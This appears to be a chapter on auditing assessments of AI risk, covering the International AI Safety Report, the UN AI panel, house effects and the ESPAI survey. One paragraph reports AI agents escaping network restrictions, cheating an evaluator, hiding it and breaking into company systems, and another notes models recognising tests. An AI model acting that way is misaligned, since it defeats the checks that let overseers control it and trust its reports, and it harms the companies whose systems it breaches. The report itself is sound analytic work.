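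Pielke has an interest in the dispute, because he co-wrote four of the eight missing studies and says an IPCC official told him he would never be invited to take part. But anyone can check whether the authors cited those papers. The self-citations are harder to interpret, because leading specialists on a narrow subject have often written much of the important work. Pielke also says the physical science working group has mostly "played things straight" in his areas of expertise.

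The growth of climate research makes selective citation harder to prevent. The IPCC cited more than 60% of the relevant literature in its first assessment but only about 20% in its fifth. Authors now have to choose which studies to discuss, and even an honest author may choose the ones she knows best.

The IPCC has produced both low estimates of sea-level rise and an alarming date for the loss of glaciers. A reader who knows only that a panel follows IPCC procedures can't tell whether to adjust its findings up or down.

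### The US Energy Department's climate group

In 2025 the US Department of Energy produced a climate assessment in a very different way. Energy Secretary Chris Wright personally chose five authors: John Christy, Judith Curry, Steven Koonin, Ross McKitrick and Roy Spencer. All had relevant experience; Christy and Spencer, for example, maintain a well-known satellite record of temperatures. But all five were known for challenging mainstream assessments of climate change, and Wright included no one who defended those assessments. In this respect the group resembled Team B.

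The five started in early April and had until 28 May to deliver a draft, while IPCC authors had more than three years to write their 2021 report. The five argued that warming caused by carbon dioxide appears to do less economic damage than commonly believed. The department published their report on 29 July, and the same day the Environmental Protection Agency cited it in a proposal to withdraw its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health. The agency had announced in March that it was reconsidering the finding, so the political commitment came before the five began writing.

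The department invited public comments only after the agency had used the report. More than 85 scientists, led by Andrew Dessler and Robert Kopp, replied with a critique of over 400 pages. They argued that the report cited studies selectively and misrepresented research. Some respondents had worked on the assessments that the report criticised, so the number of respondents matters less than the specific errors they identified. Hausfather and Santer both said the report had misrepresented their own work, and readers can check such complaints against the original papers. In September the US National Academies concluded that the evidence of harm from greenhouse gases was beyond scientific dispute.

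Two campaign groups, the Environmental Defense Fund and the Union of Concerned Scientists, sued in August, and Wright dissolved the group in early September. In January 2026 federal judge William Young ruled that the department had broken the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which requires official advisory groups to be fairly balanced and to hold open meetings. He ruled on how the department had set up and run the group, not on whether the authors' scientific claims were correct.

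A team of critics can still be useful. If the IPCC overlooks good papers, as Pielke claims, outsiders may be the most likely to notice. A government could ask such a team for a critique, publish the IPCC authors' reply beside it and have someone independent judge the disagreements. The department instead presented the work of five critics as a review of the science.

### Eight questions for any panel

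A reader can ask these questions of a panel on any subject, including AI. A bad answer shows where influence could have affected a finding, though it doesn't make the finding false.

1. **Who chose the questions?** Look for the original terms of reference and for important subjects that they leave out.
2. **Who nominated the authors, and who selected them?** It is safer if different people do each job. Check whether the authors disagreed with one another in public before they joined.
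3. **What interests did the authors declare?** The best panels publish the declarations and explain what they did about each conflict.
4. **Who could comment on the drafts, and for how long?** The IPCC normally allows experts eight weeks. Comments that arrive after officials have used the report are of little help.
5. **Did the authors reply to criticism in public?** Find the strongest objection you know of and read the reply. Check whether anyone other than the authors judged it adequate.
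6. **Who could change the summary?** Compare it with the full report, especially where a finding would be expensive or embarrassing for whoever approved the text.
7. **How does the panel treat dangers that it can't put a number on?** It should describe them and say why it has no estimate.
8. **Who controls the budget, the publication date and the correction of errors?** A sponsor who can't edit a report may still be able to delay it until after a decision.

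## Audit the official assessments of AI

Two international bodies now assess the dangers of AI for governments. The second edition of the International AI Safety Report came out in February 2026, and a United Nations panel published a preliminary report in July. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, chairs the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel. Unlike the IPCC, neither body asks governments to approve its text line by line, so a reader has to look for influence mainly in who chose the authors and the subjects.

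### The International AI Safety Report

Governments asked for the report at a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and Britain, as host, commissioned Bengio to produce it. According to the UK government (2025), Britain will provide the secretariat until the participating countries agree on a long-term international host. The Crown owns the copyright to the new edition, in which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) list nine secretariat staff from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, and five from Mila, Bengio's research institute in Montreal.

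The chair of the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) has unusual power, because the report's rules give him the final decision on its scope, writers and wording. An Expert Advisory Panel of government nominees comments on drafts. If its members can't agree, the chair decides, and those who still object can have their views noted in a footnote or appendix. A single government therefore can't weaken a finding by withholding consent, but little would stop a chair from favouring his own opinions.

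The government wrote those procedures for the first report and expected to update them before any later one. The notice page for the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024), last changed in July 2025, records a new list of panel members but no new rules. In the 2026 edition the chair keeps "ultimate responsibility", yet the writers "jointly had full discretion" over the content, so an outsider can't tell whose view would have prevailed if they disagreed.

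Unlike Team B, Bengio's group includes people who disagree with one another. His senior advisers include Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who have both warned about human extinction, but also Arvind Narayanan, a well-known sceptic of such warnings, and Thomas Dietterich, who refused to answer the 2023 ESPAI questions. Among the writers are Sayash Kapoor, Narayanan's frequent co-author, and several people who work for organisations that specialise in the risks of advanced AI, such as Apollo Research and SaferAI. Readers cannot tell from the names how much of the disagreement survived the editing.

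Outside specialists read early drafts. Government nominees, senior advisers, civil society groups and 18 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, then read a combined draft. The writers used their comments "where appropriate", but the Safety Report's account of this process does not mention publishing the comments or the replies. Its readers have to trust the writers, because they can't look up whether someone asked for a softer sentence and how the writers replied, as IPCC readers can.

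The 2024 principles call for transparency about contributors' interests, but the list of contributors gives their employers and not their shareholdings, grants or consultancies. Bengio's entry, for example, includes LawZero, a non-profit he founded in 2025 to develop safer AI, whose first donors included Open Philanthropy. LawZero will find it easier to raise money if people take the danger seriously, but only readers who already know what it does would notice this.

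Publicity for the report makes government support sound stronger than it is. AAP's press release *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* describes the report as "backed by" the advisory panel, but according to the report itself, the panel gave only technical feedback. The nominees' role is also to "share and promote" the findings at home, according to the membership list for the UK government's *International AI Safety Report*. Someone who must later promote a report may be reluctant to describe its weaknesses in public.

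The United States declined to back the 2026 edition, although the 2025 edition had named its Commerce Department. Bengio confirmed that American officials commented on earlier drafts but would not sign the final version. The new edition lists nominees from 29 countries, including China, and three international organisations. When a journalist asked about the decision, the Commerce Department did not explain it. The United States had left the World Health Organization and the Paris climate agreement in January, so the refusal may have been part of a wider withdrawal from international bodies. Without a stated objection, the refusal is not evidence that any particular finding is wrong.

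### The UN panel

The UN General Assembly established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. The Secretary-General proposed a shortlist, and in February 2026 the Assembly appointed 40 members for three years. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that the selection extended across 140 countries. No country has more than two members, so the United States and China, which develop almost all the leading models, together have only four of the 40.

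The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) first met in March and published its preliminary report on 1 July, after one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online meetings. It had to finish in time for a UN conference on AI governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. In the report, the panel says that wider consultation with outside experts is still to come. The first comprehensive report is due in 2027.

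Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic fund built on technology wealth, gave money or other help. The secretariat is in the UN's technology office, but the staff who help with drafting are answerable to the panel on matters of substance. Members promise not to take instructions from any government or other source, but this doesn't prevent them from being influenced by shares in an AI company or a long-held opinion.

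The launch announcement by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) calls members "independent of any government, company or institution". The panel's report claims only that they serve in a personal capacity. Its membership list gives each person's country but not their employer, so readers have to find out for themselves that Silvio Savarese has led AI research at the software company Salesforce, or that Joëlle Barral has worked for Google DeepMind.

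The panel describes its report as a "broad consensus" and adds that "no member is expected to endorse every single point". Some members may still agree with all of it, so critics and journalists would misstate the panel's words if they shortened them to say that no member endorses every point.

Either way, a general disclaimer is nearly useless to a reader. Suppose each of the 40 members independently rejects 5% of the findings. The chance that a given finding has at least one opponent is

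1 − 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 87%,

even though the average finding has 95% support. The same disclaimer would fit a panel that had split 22 to 18 on its most alarming conclusion. A note of how many members rejected a finding, and why, would separate the two cases. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) had proposed that an advisory council review the annual report and add footnotes.

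The table applies the main checks to both reports.

| Check | Safety Report, February 2026 | UN preliminary report, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who set the scope? | The chair, within a mandate from the 2023 summit | The panel, within a UN resolution that excludes military AI |
| Who chose the authors? | The chair, with advice from the secretariat | The Secretary-General proposed them and the General Assembly appointed them |
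| What interests did they declare? | Employers, in the list of contributors | None individually, beyond a pledge to refuse instructions |
| Who reviewed drafts? | Specialists, government nominees, companies and civil society groups | Mainly the panel itself, with wider consultation to follow |
| Who could change the text? | The writers and the chair | The panel |
| How does dissent appear? | The 2024 rules allow footnotes or an appendix | A general disclaimer |
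| What about dangers without a number? | Scenarios, with forecasts from outside bodies | A list of gaps in the evidence |
| Who supplies money or staff? | The UK government and Mila supply the secretariat | Three governments, one private fund and UN bodies |
| What fixed the date? | A summit in India | A UN conference in Geneva |
| Do the authors explain changes? | Yes, in a list of developments since 2025 | There is no earlier edition |

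The Safety Report had a more thorough review than the UN panel, but the UN panel had a broader system of appointment. Both are weak on the interests of individual authors and on published replies to critics.

### The criticism from Umeå

A week after the UN report appeared, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden questioned whether the panel had shown that it was independent (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026, *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*). They stress that they are not alleging capture by donors or companies.

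The strongest complaint from Tucker and colleagues is about the UN panel's disclosure of interests. The panel named its donors but did not disclose the amounts or conditions, and it published no declarations by individual members. The European Medicines Agency puts its experts' declarations in a searchable database. Even the IPCC, which keeps its forms confidential, has a standing committee review them. Tucker and colleagues want the panel to publish the declarations and to set rules for when a member must withdraw from a discussion.

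They also object that the report smooths over disagreement, although the panel's mandate is to document it. This objection doesn't depend on their misquotation of the disclaimer, described above. The panel does better on some economic questions. For instance, it explains that productivity forecasts differ because researchers make different assumptions about how fast firms will adopt AI. But it never identifies which of its members hold which view.

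Critics also object that the panel warns against companies testing their own products, then relies on evidence from those companies and from groups close to them. One of their examples is METR's estimate of how fast the length of tasks that AI can complete is doubling. METR is not a developer but depends on developers for access. Nobody can assess the most advanced models without such evidence, so excluding it would make the report worse. The panel could label each important result with who ran the test and who paid for it, so readers could discount it as they see fit.

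Tucker and colleagues are less convincing when they write that the report puts catastrophic risk first and covers present harms thinly. Of its eight headline findings, one is about AI capabilities advancing faster than measurement and governance, and another is about AI agents, which can carry out tasks with little supervision. The rest cover subjects such as unequal access, neglected languages, false information and children's rights. The summary of current risks opens with child sexual abuse material and harm to users' mental health. The panel's later choice of topic supports their criticism better. In July it listed the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance among the likely subjects of its shorter briefs, but the first brief, published on 21 September, was about losing control of AI.

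Between May and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing got around network restrictions, cheated an evaluator, tried to hide the cheating, and broke into parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, draws on both companies' disclosures and an independent investigation by METR. It gives no probability for a severe loss of control and makes no recommendations.

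Three of the Umeå researchers, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), replied in October with *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*. They argue that OpenAI gave its agents a fixed goal and weak barriers, so the break-in was an ordinary security failure for which the company should be liable. They think words such as "willingly" attribute human motives to software and distract readers from the people who built it. Salvaggio (2026) had already criticised the July report on similar grounds in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, though he approved of a passage that attributed harm to decisions about design and deployment.

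The two explanations are compatible. A company can train an agent badly, which gives it a harmful goal, and also confine it badly, which lets it act on that goal. The panel's press release even gives neglect of basic cybersecurity as the "immediate lesson". But the emphasis affects policy, because readers who see a technical mystery will want research, while those who see negligence will want lawsuits. Tucker and colleagues also quote the brief's statement that some experts find human extinction plausible while others dismiss it. As with the 2002 white paper on Iraq, a reader would want to know which experts hold each view and why.

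The panel does not appear to have answered the critics directly. But its September press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026), bears on one of their questions, whether governments can filter the findings. It says that the secretariat does not direct the scientific work and that the findings need no UN review or approval. That separation is less clear in public, because Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN official who coordinates the secretariat, also promoted the July report, calling its account of AI's unequal effects "impossible to set aside".

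The critics disclosed ties of their own. Virginia Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, so she has a reason to want it to succeed, but she may also prefer her own idea of how it should work. The European Union helps fund the critics' laboratory, and they want the panel to build on existing rules, including the EU's AI Act. Their publisher, Tech Policy Press, has received money from the Omidyar Network, so its editors published criticism of a project that one of their funders supports. These ties don't affect the main complaint, because anyone can check whether the panel has published its members' interests.

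### What it means that Bengio leads both

The two reports are not independent of each other. Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, members of the UN panel, were also senior advisers to the Safety Report, and Gill was on its first advisory panel, according to *30 countries to contribute to International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety*. The UN panel's reference list includes the Safety Report twice, as if it were two sources. Both reports also describe an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, who may act too late if they wait for firm evidence. The UN panel cites the Safety Report for this idea, so its appearance in both reports is not independent agreement.

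A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a panel would warn of serious danger 80% of the time if the danger were real and 40% of the time if it weren't. As in the earlier example of two experts, one warning takes a reader from even odds to 67%, and an independent second one to 80%. But if there is a 50% chance that the second panel simply repeats the first, its warning has a likelihood ratio of

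(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.9 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 1.3,

and the reader should stop at 72%. The second report still adds something, because 37 of the UN panel's 40 members had no listed role in the Safety Report as chair, writer or senior adviser.

Bengio's opinions are more likely to affect the Safety Report than the UN assessment, because he has the final say over the report. At the UN, the members elected him as one of two co-chairs, alongside Maria Ressa, a journalist known for her work on disinformation.

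Yoshua Bengio is an advocate as well as an assessor. *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, given on 23 September, two days after the UN panel's brief came out, called for licences for the most advanced AI and for compulsory liability insurance. The panel is not supposed to prescribe policy, and its brief had declined to estimate when a severe loss of control might happen. Bengio said that "the dangers are real and imminent", though he acknowledged that the future was uncertain and debated, and the dangers he meant included misuse and the concentration of power. Listeners could easily have taken his personal judgment for the panel's.

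Scientists are entitled to campaign, and it would be odd for one who believes the evidence shows a grave danger to keep quiet. By the standard of the IPCC (2024), Bengio's beliefs are a bias to balance and don't disqualify him, but they make it more important that the other authors can overrule him or record a dissent. His post at LawZero, unlike his beliefs, is an interest he should declare. His speech also gives readers a way to test him later. If new evidence is reassuring, they can see whether he signs a finding that weakens his own public case.

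### Compare names, mandates and successive texts

Government bodies often change direction without announcing that any conclusion was wrong. A reader can detect this by comparing the old and new versions of a body's name, official mandate and main publications.

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It said the institute would concentrate on threats such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, also said the institute's work would not change. The institute's later projects help to show which statement to believe. In July 2025 it launched a £15 million fund for alignment research, so it was clearly still working on the problem of controlling advanced AI, and that part of its work changed less than the new name suggested.

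The American change went further. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which remained part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Lutnick complained that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. He told the centre to test AI for threats to national security, examine foreign systems and resist burdensome foreign rules on American technology. That September the centre reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were less capable and less secure than American ones. The result may well be right, and others can repeat many of the tests because DeepSeek's models are free to download. But a body with this mandate will look harder for faults in Chinese models than in American ones, so its publications as a whole will favour American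 models even if each is accurate.

A month after the renaming, the White House's AI Action Plan told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance from 2023 that many organisations use. The framework recommends giving priority to diversity and inclusion among the staff who manage AI risks, and an elected government may withdraw that recommendation because it has other values. NIST's 2024 companion guide on generative AI also describes how such systems make it easier to produce false content on a large scale, which is a factual claim whose truth doesn't depend on the government's values.

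A new government may properly change a body's remit, for example by telling it to study cyberattacks instead of misinformation. But the body needs new evidence to change a finding, for example to announce that AI-generated misinformation is harmless. To tell which has changed, a reader can take a factual statement from the old text and look for it in the new one. If the statement is still there, that finding has not changed. If the new text contradicts it, the body should cite the study or test that changed its view. If the statement is missing, the reader should check whether the whole subject was dropped, which suggests a new remit, or only the unwelcome conclusion.

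Narrowing a report's scope can still mislead readers. Suppose a report covers ten dangers and rates four as serious, and officials then remove three of those four. The next edition rates one danger in seven as serious, or 14% instead of 40%, although no expert has changed a rating. Anyone who compares only the headline percentages will conclude that AI has become safer.

The 2026 Safety Report has a narrower scope than the 2025 edition, leaving out bias, environmental effects, privacy and copyright. It discloses this in a footnote and explains that the aim was to concentrate on risks from the most advanced systems and to complement the UN panel. The change of remit was open, but it left a gap because the UN panel had not yet met when the report came out.

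Political pressure is one possible explanation for the narrower scope, since the secretariat's host had stopped focusing on bias a year earlier. But the government's announcement about the institute doesn't explain why copyright and the environment were dropped too. The chair's own interest in advanced systems would also have been a reason to narrow the scope, as would a sensible division of labour with the UN. Bengio writes that he narrowed it after "extensive consultation", and the responses to that consultation would show who asked for the change.

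The same edition also shows how to report a changed finding. According to the 2025–26 comparison near the front, AI agents could reliably do some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. It also says that safety testing has become less reliable because models more often recognise when someone is testing them. In both cases a reader can look up the evidence and decide whether it justifies the revision.

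All of these comparisons require the old text, which a government can remove from its website. The UN panel has promised to keep earlier versions of its September brief online whenever it posts a new version. If a body has made no such promise, readers should save each edition on the day it appears.

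## Combine the findings and adjust the estimate

After making these checks, a reader will usually have several reasons for doubt but no proof of bias. A survey may have a low response rate and a funder with strong views, or a panel may not have published its members' interests. Ignoring such findings would be careless, and so would throwing out an estimate because of whom its authors know. The reader has to decide how much each finding should count and whether it suggests the estimate is too high or too low.

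### How much a sign of influence counts

A sign of influence is evidence of bias only if it is more common in biased assessments than in unbiased ones. Bayes' rule gives the size of the change:

new odds of bias = old odds × (share of biased assessments with the sign ÷ share of unbiased assessments with the sign).

Suppose a reader starts with a 30% suspicion that a report is biased, which is odds of 3 to 7, and then finds that the summary leaves out an important caveat. If 60% of biased reports and 30% of unbiased ones have this fault, finding it doubles the odds to 6 to 7, and her suspicion rises to about 46%. If she had checked and found the caveat in the summary, she would have multiplied the original odds by 40/70, and her suspicion would have fallen to about 20%.

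These percentages are illustrative, because nobody has sorted assessments of AI danger into biased and unbiased ones and counted the faults in each. The calculation is still useful because it makes the reader ask how often an honest author would show the same sign. For example, most people who study extinction risk know others who do, so having friends in the field is about as common among careful authors as among careless ones. The ratio is then close to 1, and those friendships should barely change the reader's suspicion.

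Signs with a common cause should not count separately. Suppose a charity that worries about extinction pays for a survey, the organisers speak at its conferences, and many respondents have attended them. If these were three independent signs, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, they would raise a 30% suspicion to 77%. But all three may come from membership of one small community, and together they may raise it to little more than the 46% that one sign would justify.

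### From suspicion to an adjusted figure

To adjust an estimate, the reader also has to guess what its authors would have said without the influence. Suppose a report gives a 5% chance of catastrophe and her suspicion of bias is 46%. If the only plausible bias is one that inflated the figure from 2%, the adjusted figure is

0.46 × 2% + 0.54 × 5% ≈ 3.6%.

If a bias could equally well have hidden a figure of 10%, it is

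0.23 × 2% + 0.23 × 10% + 0.54 × 5% ≈ 5.5%.

The average has hardly moved in the second case, but anything from 2% to 10% is now plausible. An influence whose direction is unknown mainly widens the range. This is usual with AI companies, whose interests give them reasons both to overstate and to understate the danger.

Even if the reader were certain of the first kind of bias, the adjusted figure would be 2%, not zero. All of these figures are again illustrations. They estimate what the authors would have said about the danger if nothing had influenced them, and that judgment could still be wrong.

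### Experts who share their errors

The average of a large group can be far from the truth if its members make the same mistakes. Averaging cancels the errors that experts make separately, but leaves the errors they share. If all the experts are equally accurate and the errors of any two have a correlation of r, then n experts carry the weight of

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. For 40 panellists and a correlation of 0.3, this is 40 ÷ 12.7, or about three. The table gives the result for other groups, including one the size of the sample that answered ESPAI's main extinction question.

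| Correlation between errors | 10 experts | 40 experts | 1,321 experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 40 | 1,321 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 8.2 | 9.9 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The total never exceeds 1 ÷ r, however many experts join. Clemen and Winkler (1985) calculated such limits in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* and found them remarkably low.

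Adding a different kind of expert therefore helps more than adding more of the same kind. With a correlation of 0.3, a second group of 40 similar panellists raises the weight only from 3.1 to 3.2. If the newcomers' errors have a correlation of only 0.1 with those of the first group, the weight rises to 4.8.

Nobody can measure this correlation for forecasts of extinction, but experts tend to err in the same direction about AI progress. The XPT's participants underestimated how well AI would do on several tests. LEAP's experts later predicted that the best model would score 14% in 2026 on a set of hard programming problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* soon judged that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

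De Oliveira, Ishii and Lin (2023), in *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information*, studied decisions by someone who knows how reliable each source is but not how the sources are correlated. If there are two possible states of the world and two possible actions, such as approving or delaying a model that is either safe or dangerous, the strategy with the best guaranteed result uses one source and ignores the rest. This strategy suits someone who wants protection against the worst possible correlation, but a minister with good reason to think that two panels' errors only partly overlap can usually do better by using both.

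The formula concerns accuracy about the world, so it doesn't make a survey with 1,321 replies any less useful as a measure of what the respondents think.

### House effects

Opinion pollsters can measure an organisation's lean without knowing anything about its motives. *Identifiability and Falsifiability* (2023), which describes *The Economist*'s model of American elections, notes that most pollsters lean steadily towards one party. This lean is called a house effect, and it may come from how a firm finds people, words its questions or weights the answers. The model has separate terms for differences between phone and internet polls, and for one party's supporters being more willing to respond. In a simplified form,

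poll result = opinion at the time + house effect + error shared by all pollsters + chance.

Suppose two organisations ask researchers the same question about AI catastrophe three years in a row. One gets averages of 5, 6 and 7%, and the other gets 8, 9 and 10%. The steady three-point gap is the difference between their house effects, and the rise of one point a year suggests a real change in opinion. But the comparison can't show which organisation is closer to the truth, or whether both are too high.

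Election analysts can check polls against the eventual results. *Bayesian forecasting of electoral outcomes with new parties' competition* (2016) uses this comparison to split polling error into a lasting bias for each pollster and a separate bias that all pollsters share in a given election. Estimates of extinction risk can't be checked against an outcome, so a bias shared by every organisation would stay hidden.

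Estimating a polling firm's house effect also takes repeated polls. The model in *Efficient scenario analysis in real-time Bayesian election forecasting via sequential meta-posterior sampling* (2025) starts by assuming that house effects cluster around zero. It therefore treats only part of a new firm's first odd result as the firm's lean, and the rest as chance or some other error.

Few AI surveys ask questions similar enough for this method. LEAP and the Delphi study of 272 experts, for example, set very different thresholds for a catastrophe. Assumptions about policy also affect the estimates. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that the number of risks with more than a 10% chance of catastrophe fell from 18 to five when the same experts assumed people would take pragmatic steps to reduce them. *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, a national security survey by the Institute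 for Security and Technology (IST), reports that 61% of respondents put the chance of an AI catastrophe at or above the threshold they would set for continuing to pursue American leadership in AI. That answer combines a probability with a view about how much risk is acceptable.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* covers a Harvard event where another organisation reused ESPAI's extinction question, which rarely happens. But too much else differed to treat the gap between the answers as a house effect. A proper test would randomly split one list of researchers between two organisations and have both ask the identical question.

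### When an expert's motives matter

Philosophers disagree about whether a reader should consider motives. Logic textbooks usually treat an attack on a speaker's motives as a fallacy, because a sound argument stays sound whoever makes it. In the 1940s C. S. Lewis coined the word "Bulverism" for assuming that an opponent is wrong and then explaining what led him to his error. On this view, critics should first show that an estimate is wrong and only then ask why its author believes it.

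Goldman would reply that novices can't judge the argument and have to rely on the expert's word. Samuel Johnson drew the same distinction between argument and testimony in the eighteenth century. He compared testimony to an arrow from a longbow, whose force depends on the archer, and argument to an arrow from a crossbow, which flies just as hard if a child shoots it. So when novices rely on testimony, the expert's motives matter.

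A probability of extinction given without reasoning rests mostly on trust in the person giving it. In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) calls Evan Hubinger's figure of more than 10% within a decade "a hunch with a percent sign" and argues that only his reputation supports it. Some forecasters publish reasoning that readers can assess, but she is right that no data on past AI extinctions exist. Her other objection, that when AI insiders warn of extinction it is a safe bet that "someone's benefiting from the hype", is much weaker. Someone benefits from almost any claim about a large industry, true or false, so this is very little evidence about whether the warnings are right.

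It is harder to say whether motives still matter once a reader has checked the methods. A motive can distort a survey only through choices such as the sample, the questions and the analysis, so a reader who has already examined these and then discounts for the motive counts the same fault twice. But readers rarely see everything, and the usual quality checks can miss a funding effect, as the Cochrane review of company-sponsored trials showed. Readers should therefore give motives more weight when more of the work is hidden. Motives deserve little weight for a survey whose questions and answers are public, and more for a company report whose key evidence outsiders can't see.

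The philosopher G. A. Cohen noticed that philosophers who had trained at Oxford, as he had, tended to accept a distinction that those trained at Harvard rejected, although both groups knew the arguments. An AI researcher might similarly realise that she would have the opposite view of extinction risk if she had joined a different laboratory. That is a reason for her to be less confident, but the same is true of her critics, so it doesn't favour either side.

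### An audit of the 5% claim

The claim "the median AI researcher gives a 5% chance of human extinction" comes from the 2023 round of ESPAI, so a reader can apply every check to it.

**Sample.** The response rate was 15%. If worried people were slightly more likely to respond, that could have raised the median to 5%, but it could not plausibly have produced the large minority who gave 10% or more. The claim can keep its number but must drop "the median AI researcher", because nobody knows what the other 85% think.

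The question also covered permanent disempowerment and set no deadline, so "extinction" alone is the wrong description. Grace and colleagues report that the middle half of the answers to the main question spanned 19 percentage points, a spread that a single figure of 5% doesn't show.

A funder concerned about human extinction helped pay for the survey. That funding probably affects how often people hear about extinction more than it affected respondents' answers. The organisers registered their analysis plan in advance and published the results for every version of the question, so they had little opportunity to choose a number that suited them.

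There is little sign that ideologically committed campaigners produced the 5% median. It was the same among respondents who had barely thought about the subject, and half of all respondents rated everyday dangers such as misinformation before the survey mentioned extinction.

**Track record.** Grace and colleagues' respondents estimated that AI would have an even chance of being able to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in 27 years, and of being able to prove theorems worthy of a top journal in 22. About three years later, a mathematician used Anthropic's Claude model to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the Millennium problems. This counts against the respondents' sense of timing, but it isn't evidence that they over- or underestimated the danger, and the 5% estimate has no track record to support it.

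The median was also 5% on comparable questions in 2016 and 2022. That rules out a sudden rise in alarm, but people may just be choosing the same round number. The answers date from October 2023, so "gives" should be "gave".

No government commissioned the survey or approved its text. The organisers chose the questions themselves, after testing them in interviews with AI researchers and students. The paper has since appeared in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*.

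A reader could now apply the discount. With the illustrative inputs used earlier, the adjusted figure would be 3.6% if influence could only have raised the median and 5.5% if it could have moved it either way. Both are closer to 5% than the 10% that respondents gave to a different wording, so printing an adjusted figure would suggest a precision that the survey doesn't have. It is better to correct the description and keep the published number:

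In an October 2023 survey of researchers who had published at leading AI venues, 2,778 people responded, or 15% of those contacted. About half gave at least a 5% chance that AI will eventually cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Between 38% and 51%, depending on the question, gave such an outcome at least a 10% chance. These answers show that serious concern is common among AI researchers, but they don't measure the risk itself.

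Some writers have stayed close to the survey's findings. Scientific American mentioned disempowerment when it reported that half of respondents gave 5% or more. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes the 38% who gave at least a 10% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome, and correctly adds that they were assuming machines able to outperform people at every task. But the passage begins by asserting a "broad consensus" that catastrophe is a significant threat. The other 62% gave less than 10%, so the survey is better evidence of widespread concern than of consensus.

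### Mistakes an auditor can make

The easiest mistake is to check only the results you dislike. An auditor might have ten alarming reports and ten reassuring ones, all equally sound, and a set of checks that turns up some fault in 30% of sound reports. If she checks only the alarming ones, she will reject about three of them, keep all ten reassuring ones, and conclude that the evidence favours safety. She can avoid this by choosing her checks in advance and applying them to both sides, or by asking a colleague to hide the headline figures until she has judged the methods.

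Critics of a number need checking as much as its supporters do. Shendruk describes Hubinger's estimate as a chance of destruction by 2030, but he said "within the next decade" in September 2026. To support her claim that experts' guesses are no better than anyone else's, she also quotes Grace and colleagues' warning that experts often forecast badly. In the same passage, Grace and colleagues go on to say that AI researchers are among the people best placed to make informed guesses.

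Another mistake is to treat disclosure as evidence of guilt. Suppose ten organisations take money from AI companies and only five say so. If readers distrust those five and believe the others, they penalise the organisations that were honest and miss the same funding in the rest. A financial tie deserves the same discount whether the organisation disclosed it or a journalist found it, and concealment may deserve an extra one.

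Disclosing a conflict of interest doesn't remove its effect on advice. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, people estimated the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more when the estimates were high. When they had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough to make up for it. Readers therefore still have to check an expert's work when the expert has declared an interest.

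Finally, an auditor may mistake consensus for capture. Experts may agree because a funder or a fashion has captured their field or because the evidence is strong, and agreement alone can't show which. Agreement between people with opposing interests is more informative. In the adversarial collaboration, sceptics and worried experts disagreed sharply about extinction but gave almost the same forecast of how capable AI will become this century, so pressure from one camp is unlikely to explain that forecast.
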